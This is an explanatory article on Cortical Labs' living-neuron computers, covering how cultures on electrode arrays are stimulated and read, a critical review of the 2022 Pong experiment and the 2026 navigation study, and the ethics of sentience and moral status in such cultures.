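# Computers built with living human neurons: Cortical Labs and the safety and ethics of bio-digital AI

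## What a computer made with living neurons is

The Melbourne company Cortical Labs sells a biological computer in which living human nerve cells do part of the processing. The cells grow on a chip covered in electrodes. Software converts data into small electrical pulses, which the chip delivers to the cells. The chip then records the cells' electrical activity, and the software translates it into an answer or a move in a game. People in the field call this biological computing or wetware computing. Cortical Labs uses the term synthetic biological intelligence for goal-directed behaviour by neurons joined to computers, and other laboratories have also adopted the term.

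The living part is a neural culture, which is a group of neurons kept in a dish or on a chip, outside any body. A neuron signals by firing a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond, which makes the neurons it connects to more or less likely to fire. The chip underneath is a multielectrode array (MEA), a grid of electrodes that stimulate neurons and record their spikes. Cortical Labs' commercial unit, the CL1, combines a culture on an array with life support and software. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments run over the internet from Dresden on a CL1 with about 800,000 human neurons on an array of 8 square millimetres. The array has 64 electrodes, of which 60 are usable. There are more than 13,000 neurons per usable electrode, so each electrode picks up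 whichever of the many cells near it happen to be firing.

Published cell counts differ. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), an earlier survey from the same Dresden group, gives 8 million neurons, which looks like an error of one decimal place. The company's scientists have put as few as 200,000 on a chip. Even 8 million would be roughly a ten-thousandth of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

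### One signal round the loop

In *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026), a joint project of Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues gave neural cultures a task simple enough to follow pulse by pulse. A simulated agent stands in a walled six-by-six grid containing an item of "food", whose simulated odour grows stronger as the agent gets closer. At each step, the culture's spikes determine whether the agent moves forward, turns left or turns right.

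The agent has a single sensor. It reads −1 when the odour is strongest to the left, 0 when it is strongest straight ahead, and +1 when it is strongest to the right or behind. Cells cannot take in a number, only pulses, so software has to encode the reading. Zhou and colleagues used rate encoding, in which a larger number means more frequent pulses:

F(x) = Fmin + (Fmax − Fmin) × (x − xmin) / (xmax − xmin)

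Here x is the reading, xmin and xmax are the lowest and highest readings the sensor can give, and Fmin and Fmax are the slowest and fastest pulse rates the experimenters allow. The fraction measures how far x lies along the sensor's range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The pulse rate is then set the same fraction of the way from Fmin to Fmax. With limits of 4 and 40 pulses per second (hertz, Hz), one of the pairings that did well, the three readings give the following pulse rates.

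| Sensor reading | Odour strongest | Calculation | Pulse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | to the left | 4 + 36 × 0/2 | 4 Hz |
| 0 | straight ahead | 4 + 36 × 1/2 | 22 Hz |
| +1 | to the right or behind | 4 + 36 × 2/2 | 40 Hz |

A group of electrodes called the input region delivers pulses in unison at that rate. In the settings that worked best, a step lasted two or four seconds. Over two seconds, the three readings produce 8, 44 and 80 pulses. At this stage, the cells receive no other information about the grid. No electrode represents "left", and 22 Hz has no natural connection with going straight on.

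The pulses make nearby neurons fire, and activity spreads along the connections the culture has grown. The cells also keep firing spontaneously, as cultures do even without input. The array records the voltage at its electrodes, and a detector in the CL1 marks the spikes. The software then decodes the spikes into an action by counting them in three other regions of the chip, one for each move. It compares each count with a baseline from the 60 interactions before the episode and picks the move whose region is most active relative to its own baseline. In an invented example, the baseline counts are 100 for left, 200 for forward and 100 for right, and the counts for this step are 130, 210 and 95. Forward has the most spikes, but left has risen by 30 per cent and forward by only 5, so the agent turns left.

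After each move, the electrodes give the culture feedback, a pattern of stimulation that depends on the move's score. Reaching the food scores 2 points, hitting a wall loses 0.2, and any other move earns a score equal to the change in odour. After a positive score, the electrodes deliver five short, regular bursts at 100 Hz. After a score of zero or less, they deliver irregular pulses through randomly chosen electrodes. The feedback lasts twice as long as the step did, and the sensor then takes a new reading at the agent's current position. Engineers call this a closed loop because the culture's output changes the stimulation it receives next.

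Zhou and colleagues write one pass round the loop as y = d(b(e(x))), where e is the encoder, b the biology and d the decoder. During a trial e and d stay fixed, but b can change because neurons strengthen and weaken their connections as they fire, which biologists call plasticity. If the agent gets steadily better at finding food, and controls rule out luck, the improvement must come from changes in the cells.

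*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) uses the free energy principle, a theory by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, to explain why regular pulses after a good move should make the next good move more likely. According to this theory, neural systems tend to reduce the unpredictability of their input, either by revising their predictions or by acting on their surroundings. Cells should therefore drift away from activity patterns that bring on random stimulation. The method could work even if the theory is wrong. A later review, *Harnessing Intelligence from Brain Cells In Vitro* (Kagan, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), accepts that feedback could be based on several other principles, probably with different results.

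In their digit study, Schottlender and colleagues call a tenth of a second of 100 Hz pulses a reward and four seconds of 5 Hz pulses a punishment. These are standard machine-learning terms that describe the experimenter's aim. They aren't evidence that anything in the dish finds one pattern nicer than the other.

Some experiments leave the loop open, sending no feedback to the cells. In reservoir computing, software stimulates a culture, records the response, and trains an ordinary statistical model to tell one response from another. Kagan and colleagues point out in the 2025 review that the neurons in such a set-up do not learn to connect an input with a desired response; the external model does all the learning. The Dresden group combined both approaches. They shrank images of handwritten digits to 16 squares, turned the brightness of each square into the spacing of a burst of pulses, and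 trained a decoder on the culture's responses with the loop open. They then froze the decoder and switched on the feedback. The accuracy of such a system depends on the software as well as the cells, so one has to compare the two phases before concluding that the neurons learned anything.

### From a blood cell to a working chip

The neurons start as blood or skin cells from a consenting adult. Technicians reset them into induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs), which multiply readily and can become other types of cell. To turn iPSCs into neurons, technicians imitate the stages of embryonic development, using chemicals to block particular signalling pathways at particular times. The iPSCs become neural stem cells, which mature into neurons typical of the cortex, the hippocampus or some other part of the brain. A quicker method is to force the cells to overproduce a protein that switches on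 the neuronal programme. This yields a nearly pure population of one cell type. Kagan and colleagues see that purity as a drawback for some purposes, since part of what a network does comes from interactions between different types of cell.

Earlier laboratories mostly took neurons from rodent embryos. Getting more neurons meant killing more animals, and the cultures typically lasted weeks. With iPSCs, a few donors can supply many cultures.

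Zhou and colleagues describe a slow routine. They froze cortical cells 30 days into the process and hippocampal cells at 40, and after thawing used only batches in which more than 90 per cent of the cells were alive. They coated each chip with two substances that help neurons stick. For the mixed cultures, they added 100,000 cortical and 100,000 hippocampal neurons in a five-microlitre drop, sometimes on top of a layer of astrocytes, which are brain support cells. After a week, a one-day drug treatment stopped cells that were still dividing. They did not test a culture until 60 days after seeding. During this time they kept the cells at body temperature in an atmosphere with 5 per cent carbon dioxide and replaced half of the nutrient fluid three times a week.

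The CL1 automates some of this care. It keeps the culture in its own small incubator, and a pump can supply fresh fluid and remove waste. But in three of the four experimental groups in the navigation study, people still changed the fluid by hand every day. In their survey, Schottlender and colleagues put the maximum lifespan of a culture in the CL1 at six months. Before then, the cells age and their responses drift, whether or not they are given a task. Two cultures made the same way will not behave identically.

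### Organoids, brain implants and artificial neural networks

The cultures in the navigation study were flat layers of cells. An organoid is a three-dimensional ball of stem-cell tissue that develops some features of an organ, in this case the brain. The methods for growing the two are similar, but to make an organoid, growers move the cells at an early stage into plates that the cells cannot easily stick to, so they clump together and organise themselves. An organoid can have a more complex structure and more complex electrical activity than a flat layer, but it is harder to wire up because a flat electrode array touches only its outer surface.

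Most of the ethical discussion has been about organoids, on the assumption that their greater complexity may bring new properties. Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues (2023), in *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, think the division between monolayers and organoids is too crude. Both kinds of tissue vary widely in size and in their mix of cells, and there is a continuum between a simple layer and a complex assembly of organoids. That seems right, so whether a tissue is called a monolayer or an organoid is a poor guide to how worried to be about it.

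A brain-computer interface also connects neurons to electronics, but its neurons belong to a living person or animal, and its usual purpose is to restore movement, sensation or thought. Cortical Labs' systems involve no whole organism, so a culture on a chip cannot describe what stimulation feels like or ask for it to stop, the way a patient with an implant can.

The networks behind ordinary AI are neural only by analogy. Their basic unit multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds them up and passes on a result, whereas a real neuron does far more. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which an artificial network needed five to eight hidden layers to reproduce the input and output of one human cortical neuron. An algorithm trains an artificial network by calculating how each weight contributed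 to an error and adjusting that weight. Engineers cannot read or set the connections in a culture of living neurons, but they can stimulate it, wait, and see whether it responds differently. They also cannot save a trained culture as a file and load it into a fresh chip, so whatever the cells have learned is lost when they die.

Comparisons like this tend to overstate what cultured neurons can do, because many of the advantages listed belong to whole brains. Evolution has given animals built-in circuits for detecting threats and recognising visual features, and a damaged brain can partly rewire itself. A layer of neurons that has never been inside an animal has the same sort of cells but lacks that architecture. Patel and colleagues, some of whom work at Cortical Labs, say that engineered cultures do not fully reproduce the brain's modular and hierarchical organisation.

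### How the field began

The first closed-loop prototype using living neurons dates from 2000, according to a survey by Schottlender and colleagues, when a team connected neurons from a lamprey, an eel-like fish, to a mobile robot. Soon afterwards, Shahaf and Marom reported that cortical networks in a dish could learn from feedback. DeMarse and colleagues used a culture to control a simulated animal and later worked on flight simulation. In MEART, an art project shown at exhibitions, spikes from rat neurons moved markers across paper, and footage of the drawing supplied the next round of stimulation.

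How much the cells learned in those years is open to dispute. In 2023, Kagan and colleagues wrote that early studies of goal-directed behaviour were too fragile or gave too little detail to establish learning, and that some were never fully peer reviewed. They accept that work from the period showed that closed-loop stimulation changes cultures more than open-loop stimulation does. Brett Kagan is a founder of Cortical Labs and holds shares in it, so he stands to benefit if the older work looks preliminary.

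Takahashi and Yamanaka introduced iPSCs in 2006, which eventually gave laboratories a steady supply of human neurons, and electrode arrays became denser and more precise. Hon Weng Chong, Andy Kitchen and Kagan founded Cortical Labs in 2019. In 2022 the company and its academic partners published the experiment that made it well known, in which cultures of human and mouse neurons controlled the paddle in a simplified version of the video game Pong and hit the ball more often as a session went on. Cortical Labs says on its website that the neurons "taught themselves how to play Pong". This overstates the neurons' role, because people chose the code, the regions that moved the paddle and the feedback.

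The CL1 followed in 2025, along with a cloud service that lets researchers elsewhere run experiments on cultures in Melbourne. The other main platform, from the Swiss company FinalSpark, offers remote access to small balls of human neurons called organoids. According to the survey by Schottlender and colleagues, the platform has four arrays that each hold up to four organoids, with eight electrodes per organoid, and the tissue lasts between two and twelve weeks.

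Cortical Labs staff wrote or helped to write much of the scientific literature on the company's technology, including the Pong paper, the navigation study and the 2023 and 2025 reviews. The Dresden group is outside the company but depends on its machines.

### Sentience, responsiveness, agency and moral status

The title of the Pong paper says that the neurons "exhibit sentience", a phrase that has caused much confusion. In 2022, Kagan and colleagues formally defined a system as sentient if it is "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A culture that changes its firing after feedback plausibly meets that definition, but a thermostat that learns when a household gets up arguably does too. A better name for this property is responsiveness, meaning adaptive reaction to input, which does not imply feeling.

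In most ethical debate, sentience means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. Agency is the separate capacity to act toward goals. Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others owe it something. A valuable painting lacks moral status because the duty not to slash it is a duty to its owner or to the people who enjoy it.

The condition blindsight shows that some of these properties can occur without others. Some people with damage to the visual part of the brain report seeing nothing in a region of their visual field, yet they can respond to objects there, for instance by pointing at them. In the 2023 paper, Kagan and colleagues use such patients to argue that performing a function is not enough to show conscious experience. The patient's pointing is responsive and serves a goal, so in that narrow respect it also looks like agency,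 but the patient reports no visual experience of the object. The patient's moral status does not depend on the pointing.

The example is limited because a blindsight patient is a conscious person with one function missing from awareness. Researchers know it is missing because the patient tells them, which a neural culture cannot do. Blindsight therefore undermines the inference that a culture feels something because it learned to steer, but it gives no reason to think that the culture feels nothing.

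The idea that moral status depends on sentience is a philosophical position, which Kagan and colleagues trace to Jeremy Bentham. He held that moral concern for animals should depend on whether they can suffer, not on whether they can reason or talk. On this view, even human-like intelligence would not by itself give a culture moral status, though Kagan and colleagues add that the neural architecture such intelligence requires might also make richer experience possible. A philosopher who thinks agency alone can ground moral status would reject Bentham's test and could grant that status to a culture that really pursued goals, whether or not it felt anything.

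## The Pong experiment of 2022

In December 2021 Kagan and colleagues posted a preprint about DishBrain, the system they built for the Pong experiment. The journal *Neuron* published the final version in October 2022. The game had one paddle and no opponent, and a ball bounced around a walled area until the paddle missed it. The team wanted to know whether neurons would get better at hitting the ball if the pulses they received depended on how well they played.

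### The game on the chip

The team used a commercial array, since the CL1 did not exist yet. The array had about 26,000 electrodes in 8 square millimetres and could record from 1,024 of them at once. The team put roughly 800,000 mouse cells or a million human cells on each chip. The mouse neurons, which came from embryos, were ready to test after about ten days, while the human neurons, which came from stem cells, needed about eighty.

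Recording from the neurons was easier than stimulating them. In practice, the hardware could send separately controlled pulses through only eight electrodes, all in a part of the chip that the team called the sensory area. The choice of electrode indicated the ball's vertical position relative to the paddle. The pulse rate indicated the ball's distance from the paddle, rising linearly from 4 Hz at the far wall to 40 Hz at the paddle.

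The rest of the recording electrodes lay in four motor regions. Spikes in two of them moved the paddle up, and spikes in the other two moved it down. Every hundredth of a second, the software counted the spikes and moved the paddle in the direction of the more active pair. It also rescaled the counts, because otherwise a culture with naturally more active cells on one side would have driven the paddle straight into a corner. The layout was the same for every culture, but the cells had settled and connected at random, so any useful link between the sensory area and the motor regions had to come from the cells.

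After a hit, all eight electrodes fired together at 100 Hz for 100 milliseconds, and play continued. After a miss, the electrodes delivered pulses at 5 Hz for four seconds, at random places and times and at twice the voltage. Stimulation then stopped for four seconds before the ball set off again in a random direction.

Each miss therefore stopped play for eight seconds. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 69 rallies in a 20-minute session, where a rally is one serve and any hits that follow it. At that rate, the cultures spent about nine of the twenty minutes receiving random pulses or waiting for the next ball.

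### Why random pulses might teach anything

An animal trainer can use food as a reward, and a brain has dopamine circuits that respond to rewards. Kagan said in Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong* that his team had no direct access to any such reward system, so they turned to Friston's free energy principle.

The principle starts from a measure called surprise. If a system's internal model gives an observation o the probability p(o), the surprise of that observation is −log p(o). Likely observations have low surprise and unlikely ones have high surprise. A brain cannot calculate this directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. The theory therefore proposes that it reduces a related quantity, the variational free energy F:

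F = −log p(o) + D

D measures how far the system's current beliefs about the causes of its input are from the best beliefs it could hold given that input. D is never negative, so F is never smaller than the surprise. "Belief" here is a technical term for an expectation encoded in the state of the network, and it does not imply that the network has opinions.

The system shrinks D by revising its beliefs, which over time also gives it a model that fits its input better. It can lower the surprise itself by acting on its surroundings. Friston calls this combined process active inference.

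When a culture playing Pong hits the ball, it always receives the same pattern, which it can learn to predict. The pulses after a miss are random, so the culture can't predict them. If each pulse is equally likely to come from any of eight electrodes, its location carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits of surprise, however many pulses the culture has already received. The culture can therefore reduce its surprise only by acting to avoid the random pulses, which requires putting the paddle in front of the ball. Cortical Labs' poster *Brain Cells as Biocomputers* describes higher-entropy input as a "disincentive", which leaves open whether the pulses could be unpleasant.

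The argument depends on the network being able to connect a burst of random pulses with the motor activity just before it. The feedback might also work for other reasons, because the two patterns differ in voltage, frequency, duration and synchrony as well as predictability. Kagan and colleagues note that rapid, synchronised pulses might strengthen whichever connections were active at the moment of a hit, and that random pulses might disrupt the connections behind a miss. They suggest this could be how real cells minimise free energy. But these effects could also fully explain the learning without anything minimising surprise. Takuya Isomura, a neuroscientist at the RIKEN institute in Japan who has published experiments with Friston supporting the theory, made a similar point in Scientific American's *Neurons in a Dish Learn to Play Pong*. He thought it was not yet clear whether the neurons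 were making their environment predictable or responding to some other aspect of the signals.

### The controls

The main comparison covered 399 sessions in five groups.

| Group | What moved the paddle | Sessions | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human neurons | Culture receiving ball position and feedback | 138 | 11 cultures |
| Mouse neurons | Culture receiving ball position and feedback | 101 | 9 cultures |
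| Medium only | Signals from an array with nutrient fluid and no cells | 80 | 6 arrays |
| Rest | Spontaneous firing of a culture that received no pulses | 42 | 20 cultures |
| Simulated | Random noise generated by a computer | 38 | 3 random seeds |

For each group, the team compared the first 5 minutes with the remaining 15. Their main measure was the average number of hits per rally. They also counted long rallies and aces, which are rallies where the paddle missed the first ball.

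The arrays without cells guard against a measurement error that nearly spoiled the project. An electrode that records spikes also picks up pulses from its neighbours, and if the software counts those pulses as neural activity, the ball's position leaks into the paddle's movement. During the pilot studies, Kagan and colleagues suspected that this leakage was making their control chips appear to play well. Their first filter failed when the pulses became faster and more varied, so they replaced it with software that ignored the motor regions whenever it sent a pulse. In the main experiment, the arrays without cells did not improve, so leakage is unlikely to explain the result.

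The simulated group shows that a randomly moving paddle does not improve by luck as the game goes on. The team also tested human kidney cells, which are not electrically active, and found no improvement, so a layer of living tissue over the electrodes is not enough. The simulated paddle travelled furthest but played no better than the other controls, so the neurons did not succeed by moving the paddle more. The cultures' average firing rate stayed level during play, which rules out a general rise in activity.

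The resting cultures are a weaker control. They received no pulses, so any kind of stimulation could explain a difference between them and the playing cultures. They also missed the first ball more often than the empty arrays did, so they are easy to outperform. Rest recordings in this system lasted 10 minutes while games lasted 20, so they are of little use for studying slow changes late in a session.

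### How much the cultures improved

Only the neurons improved, and in the last 15 minutes both human and mouse cultures scored more hits per rally than all three control groups. Results on the other measures were less consistent. Late in the session, the mouse cultures did not have significantly fewer aces than the arrays without cells, and the human cultures beat only the simulated group on long rallies.

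The paper's main text reports these results as t and p values, which do not show how large the gain was. The 2024 preprint *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* gives averages from a later comparison on the same system, using 174 human and 110 mouse sessions. These are not the same set of sessions as in 2022, so the averages can only suggest the size of the original effect.

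| Measure | Human, first 5 min | Human, last 15 min | Mouse, first 5 min | Mouse, last 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits per rally | 0.651 | 0.854 | 0.716 | 0.852 |
| Aces | 54.4% | 49.3% | 53.3% | 50.2% |
| Rallies of three or more hits | 4.5% | 10.4% | 7.3% | 12.0% |

The human cultures gained one extra hit in every five rallies, an increase of 31 per cent. The mouse cultures gained about one in every seven, or 19 per cent. The cells "never got that good at Pong", according to WNYC's *Brain cells in a lab dish learn to play Pong*. Even at the end, both kinds of culture missed the first ball about half the time.

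Part of the human cultures' gain was a recovery from a bad start. The 2024 preprint includes three software players that had barely begun to train. In the first five minutes they averaged between 0.705 and 0.716 hits per rally, which is a reasonable estimate of the score for near-random play. The mouse cultures started at that level, and the human cultures started below it. Both finished about 0.14 hits per rally, or 20 per cent, above the near-random level.

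Kagan and colleagues found that human cultures slightly outperformed mouse cultures late in the session, and took this as preliminary evidence that human neurons process information better. In the later set of sessions, the two finished with nearly the same score, at 0.854 and 0.852. The human cultures improved more only because they started lower, so the evidence that human neurons are better looks weak.

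Khajehnejad and colleagues compared the cultures' speed of learning with that of three standard reinforcement learning methods, in which a program adjusts itself to earn more reward. One was the deep Q-network (DQN), a 2010s method that estimates how much future reward each possible move will bring. They gave each program 70 rallies, to match what a culture plays in one session, and repeated the training with 150 separately initialised networks. Some versions received the whole screen as input, while others received only the ball's position, in a form close to what the cultures received. After 70 rallies, none matched the cultures' average rally length, but all three programs overtook the cultures when given tens of thousands of rallies.

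The result supports only the claim that the cultures improved with less experience than these three programs needed. The programs are designed for long training and had hardly learned anything after 70 rallies. Fast learning at this game is also not unique to living cells. The same researchers wrote a simulated agent based on active inference. It matched the human cultures, and beat them on some measures, when it could use its last seven moves to learn, but not when it could use only three.

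### Taking the feedback away

If feedback causes the improvement, removing it should prevent the improvement. Kagan and colleagues tested this in a second experiment of 486 sessions, with three sessions a day for three days. They divided human and mouse cultures between three conditions:

- Stimulus (27 cultures): the usual regular pulses after a hit and random pulses after a miss.
- Silent (17 cultures): no pulses after a hit. After a miss, all stimulation stopped for as long as the random pulses would have lasted, and the ball then restarted in a random direction.
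- No feedback (15 cultures): the electrodes kept reporting the ball's position, but hits and misses changed nothing. A missed ball bounced off the back wall and carried on.

The team scored each culture relative to its own play at rest. Only the Stimulus cultures improved significantly during a session, and by the last 15 minutes they were ahead of both other groups. The Silent cultures came second.

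This is better evidence than the first experiment because every group contained living neurons that received the ball's position. It shows that position pulses alone do not produce the improvement. Kagan and colleagues go further and interpret the ranking to mean that cultures learn more when the consequence of a miss is less predictable. Random pulses are the least predictable consequence, silence followed by a random restart is somewhat unpredictable, and a ball that keeps bouncing is the most predictable.

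The evidence for the middle step of that gradient is weak. The Silent cultures did better than the No-feedback cultures late in the session, but they did not improve significantly over time, and the team treats such improvement as the sign of learning elsewhere in the paper. The games also differed. After each miss, the Silent cultures got a new ball in a random direction, while the No-feedback cultures got the same ball bouncing back off the wall. Some of the difference in their scores may therefore reflect which balls were easier to hit.

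The amount of stimulation differed as well. Only the Stimulus cultures received the four-second bursts at double voltage, and Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics of stimulation varied between conditions. Strong pulses might change how a culture fires and improve its play even if their timing were unrelated to its performance. A yoked control would settle this by recording the feedback one culture receives during play and delivering it to a second culture at the same times, to see whether the second improves too. The 2022 study did not include one. Kagan and colleagues recommend future experiments with stimulation decoupled from the game, and with longer delays between the culture's activity and its effect.

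### The entropy measurements

Entropy is average surprise, so the team used it to look for signs of free energy minimisation inside the cultures. They grouped the recording electrodes into 18 clusters and divided time into windows of 100 milliseconds. If p is the probability of a spike in a window, the entropy in bits is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy H is zero when a spike is certain or impossible and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the probability of a spike, p, is 0.5. At p = 0.1, H is about 0.47 bits.

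The team predicted that entropy would be lower while a culture played, because the game gave it orderly input, and would jump after the random pulses that followed a miss. As predicted, entropy was lower during play than at rest and rose after random feedback. It did not change at the matching moments of rest sessions. The rise after random feedback remained when the team divided entropy by the number of spikes.

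These results fit the theory, but they also fit much simpler explanations. The theory concerns how surprising the network's input is, while the experiment measured how variable the network's own firing was. Kagan and colleagues note that the two need not change together. When spikes are sparse, anything that makes neurons fire more also raises entropy, and the team chose the higher voltage after a miss because it should force cells to fire. Almost any theory would therefore lead us to expect higher entropy after those pulses. The lower entropy during play is ambiguous too, because resting cultures received no pulses and stimulation alone may explain the difference.

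Dividing by the number of spikes does not remove the problem, because entropy does not rise in proportion to firing. H divided by p is 4.7 at p = 0.1 and 5.7 at p = 0.05. A culture that fires half as often therefore shows about 22 per cent more entropy per spike, even with no change in surprise.

The simple version of the theory, that cultures learn by avoiding states of high internal entropy, has difficulty explaining the Silent condition. After a miss, entropy per spike rose even higher in the Silent cultures than in the Stimulus cultures, so the Silent group should have learned at least as well, but it did not. Kagan and colleagues respond that the entropy of the incoming signal matters as well as that of the culture's activity, and that active inference concerns the surprise a system expects from its actions, which entropy alone does not measure. They may be right, but they introduced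 the distinction to explain a result they already had, and an account that can appeal to internal or external entropy as needed is hard to refute. They fairly describe the findings as supportive but "not conclusive".

A more precise test would vary only the predictability of the pulses. After a miss, one group could receive four seconds of random pulses, and another could receive the same number of pulses at the same voltage in a fixed pattern. The free energy principle predicts that the group given random pulses will learn more. If both groups learned equally well, the strength or timing of the pulses would explain the learning.

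### Whether the improvement was learning

The published p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. For the human cultures, Kagan and colleagues report t = 10.44 and p = 3.92 × 10⁻¹⁹. This p-value comes from treating all 138 sessions as independent, but they came from 11 cultures, an average of more than 12 sessions each. Sessions from one culture share the same cells, wiring and chance differences in growth, so they are closer to repeated measurements of one subject than to measurements of new subjects. With 11 independent observations, the same t would give a p-value of about one in a million. That would still be strong evidence, though averaging the sessions within each culture could raise or lower t.

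The experimenters did not assign cultures to conditions at random, and they knew which condition they were running. They considered randomisation unnecessary because the experiments took place in controlled environments, free of experimenter bias. But random assignment also helps prevent, for example, healthier or older cultures from ending up in one group, and cell quality mattered a great deal. Cultures with very uneven activity across the motor regions never outperformed the controls.

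The human cultures began by playing worse than chance, although untrained cultures should play at chance. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the cells may have controlled the paddle badly at first, or perhaps were exploring. A more mundane possibility is that the sudden onset of pulses disrupted the cultures and the disruption wore off. The "up" and "down" regions tended to fire together at first, which makes steering difficult, and their activity became less correlated over about five minutes. This trend is compatible with either view, but it accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation. Recovery from disruption would explain a return to chance, but both human and mouse cultures ended above chance, and the mouse cultures improved without a poor start.

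The evidence from changes in connectivity is inconclusive. Khajehnejad and colleagues compared the first and last two minutes of each session and found that activity at different points on the chip became more correlated during play but not at rest. The resting cultures received no pulses, so the increase may be a response to stimulation. The chips were opaque, so the researchers could not see the physical connections.

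Outside reactions in 2022 were mostly about how much to read into the result. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons*, Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, called the work robust. She did not find the results surprising, because networks in the brain adapt to input in the same way, and she described the cells' behaviour as "simple" circuit responses. A more sceptical post on The NESS (2022), a website run by the New England Skeptical Society, denied that the neurons played Pong at all. It said that predictable pulses reinforced random firings that happened to go in the right direction, and that the game was a way of displaying the result. This is a good objection to the phrase "playing Pong", but psychologists say a rat has learned to press a lever when its chance movements are reinforced in the same way.

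Judging by the two experiments together, feedback probably changed the cultures in a way that slightly improved their play within a single session. Without a yoked control, the experiments can't show whether a culture had to link each consequence to its own preceding activity, as the rat does.

Over three days of testing, the cultures did not reliably improve from one day to the next and seemed to start again with every session. Kagan and colleagues attribute this to using cortical cells, which they regard as unspecialised for long-term memory, and suggest trying other types of neuron. A short-lived adjustment to stimulation would also produce this pattern.

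## Controlled experiments since then: navigation, digits and touch

The Pong cultures gained roughly one extra hit in every five to seven rallies. The gain may have been small because the experimenters used only one way of turning the game into pulses, and it suited the cells badly. In May 2026 Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute Europe published the results of a search for better pulses. Zhou and colleagues ran the food-finding task in the six-by-six grid on 26 cultures for about 4,000 hours and tried 1,296 combinations of stimulation settings.

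### The search for better pulses

The team varied six settings. A tick is the software's unit of time for delivering pulses, so a step of four ticks at two ticks per second lasts two seconds.

| Setting | First round | Second round | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowest pulse rate (Hz) | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Fastest pulse rate (Hz) | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 40, 60, 80 |
| Current (microamps) | 1, 2, 2.5 | 2, 2.5 | 2.5 |
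| Pulse width (microseconds) | 40, 80, 160 | 40, 80 | 40, 80 |
| Ticks per second | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Ticks per step | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 4 | 4 |
| Combinations | 1,296 | 64 | 12 |

In the first round, 16 cultures of mixed cortical and hippocampal neurons played single episodes of 30 steps. The team then tried the 64 remaining combinations on ten new cultures of cortical neurons alone. Five of these cultures played 150 steps without a break. The other five played five episodes of 30 steps, with two minutes' rest between episodes, and did better. The team ran each combination four times and ended with 12 that consistently beat the baselines. With those 12 combinations, playing 150 steps took 15 to 30 minutes, including feedback.

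The final 12 are every possible combination of the values in the last column. Twelve chosen by chance from 64 would be unlikely to form such a regular set, so the settings probably did affect performance, unless the team picked good values at this stage and then kept all their combinations. In a statistical model that Zhou and colleagues fitted to the first round, the maximum pulse rate mattered most, and 40 to 60 Hz worked best. Stronger currents and shorter pulses also helped.

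In the second round, the input electrodes sat in the middle of the chip, with the three output regions around them at equal distances. Only the pulse rate indicated the direction of the food, so the culture had to respond most strongly in one region to pulses at 4 Hz and in another to pulses at 40 Hz or more. Zhou and colleagues call the distance between input and output a spatial gap, and argue that only the cells can bridge it when the encoder and decoder are fixed.

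They are right that a link between reading and move must run through the cells, but that link need not involve learning. A culture that has wired itself at random may happen to respond to fast pulses in one place and slow pulses in another from the start. Evidence for learning therefore has to come from change over time.

### The best recordings and the selection problem

Zhou and colleagues measured that change by agreement, the share of steps on which the decoded move matched the correct move for the sensor reading. Random moves would agree a third of the time. These figures are for the cultures that rested between episodes, with the two groups ranked by their performance in the game.

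| Group | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Worst 1% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Nutrient fluid, no cells | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Best 1%, decoder shuffled | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The best group's share of correct moves rose from 0.39 to 0.53, with almost all of the gain in the last episode. This small group must consist of individual runs, because one per cent of 64 combinations is less than one combination. Every published figure for the group corresponds to a whole number of correct moves out of 392, which fits 14 recordings of 28 scored moves each. If that is the group's size, correct moves rose from 154 to 207, in recordings from at most five cultures.

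Zhou and colleagues picked these recordings because they scored well, which makes their good scores hard to interpret. Five cultures playing 64 combinations four times each would produce 1,280 recordings. If every culture moved at random, an average recording would have about 47 of 140 scored moves right, but the luckiest 1 per cent would average about 62, an agreement of 0.44. The real group averaged 0.40 over its five episodes. Luck would have inflated the real figure by less than in this example, because the team ranked recordings by performance in the game, which depends only partly on agreement. Still, an average of 0.40 among the best 1 per cent is poor evidence of learning.

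Luck alone does not easily explain the rise, because if the team ranked recordings by total score, luck should have lifted all five episodes about equally. But the responses of living cultures drift. If the drift is random, some cultures will happen to steer better by the fifth episode than they did at first, and others worse. Ranking by total score would then tend to put recordings that improved in the best group and recordings that declined in the worst, which is the pattern in the table. Zhou and colleagues interpret the decline in the worst group as real adaptation in an unhelpful direction, but random drift would look the same.

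Averaging over all the recordings would help distinguish learning from aimless drift, because only the drift should cancel out. The published agreement tables cover the best and worst 1, 5 and 10 per cent. Agreement in the last episode is 0.53 for the best 1 per cent and 0.42 for the best 10 per cent.

Neither control in the table addresses this problem. On the chips without cells, agreement was far below a third, and in at least half of the runs it had no trend. The food appeared in the same places in every episode, so an agent with no variation at its electrodes would repeat the same moves, perhaps driving into a wall and staying there. This control shows that the hardware alone does not produce the rise. But a chip that always makes the same moves can't have a lucky run or drift, so it can't show how much luck and drift contributed to the best recordings.

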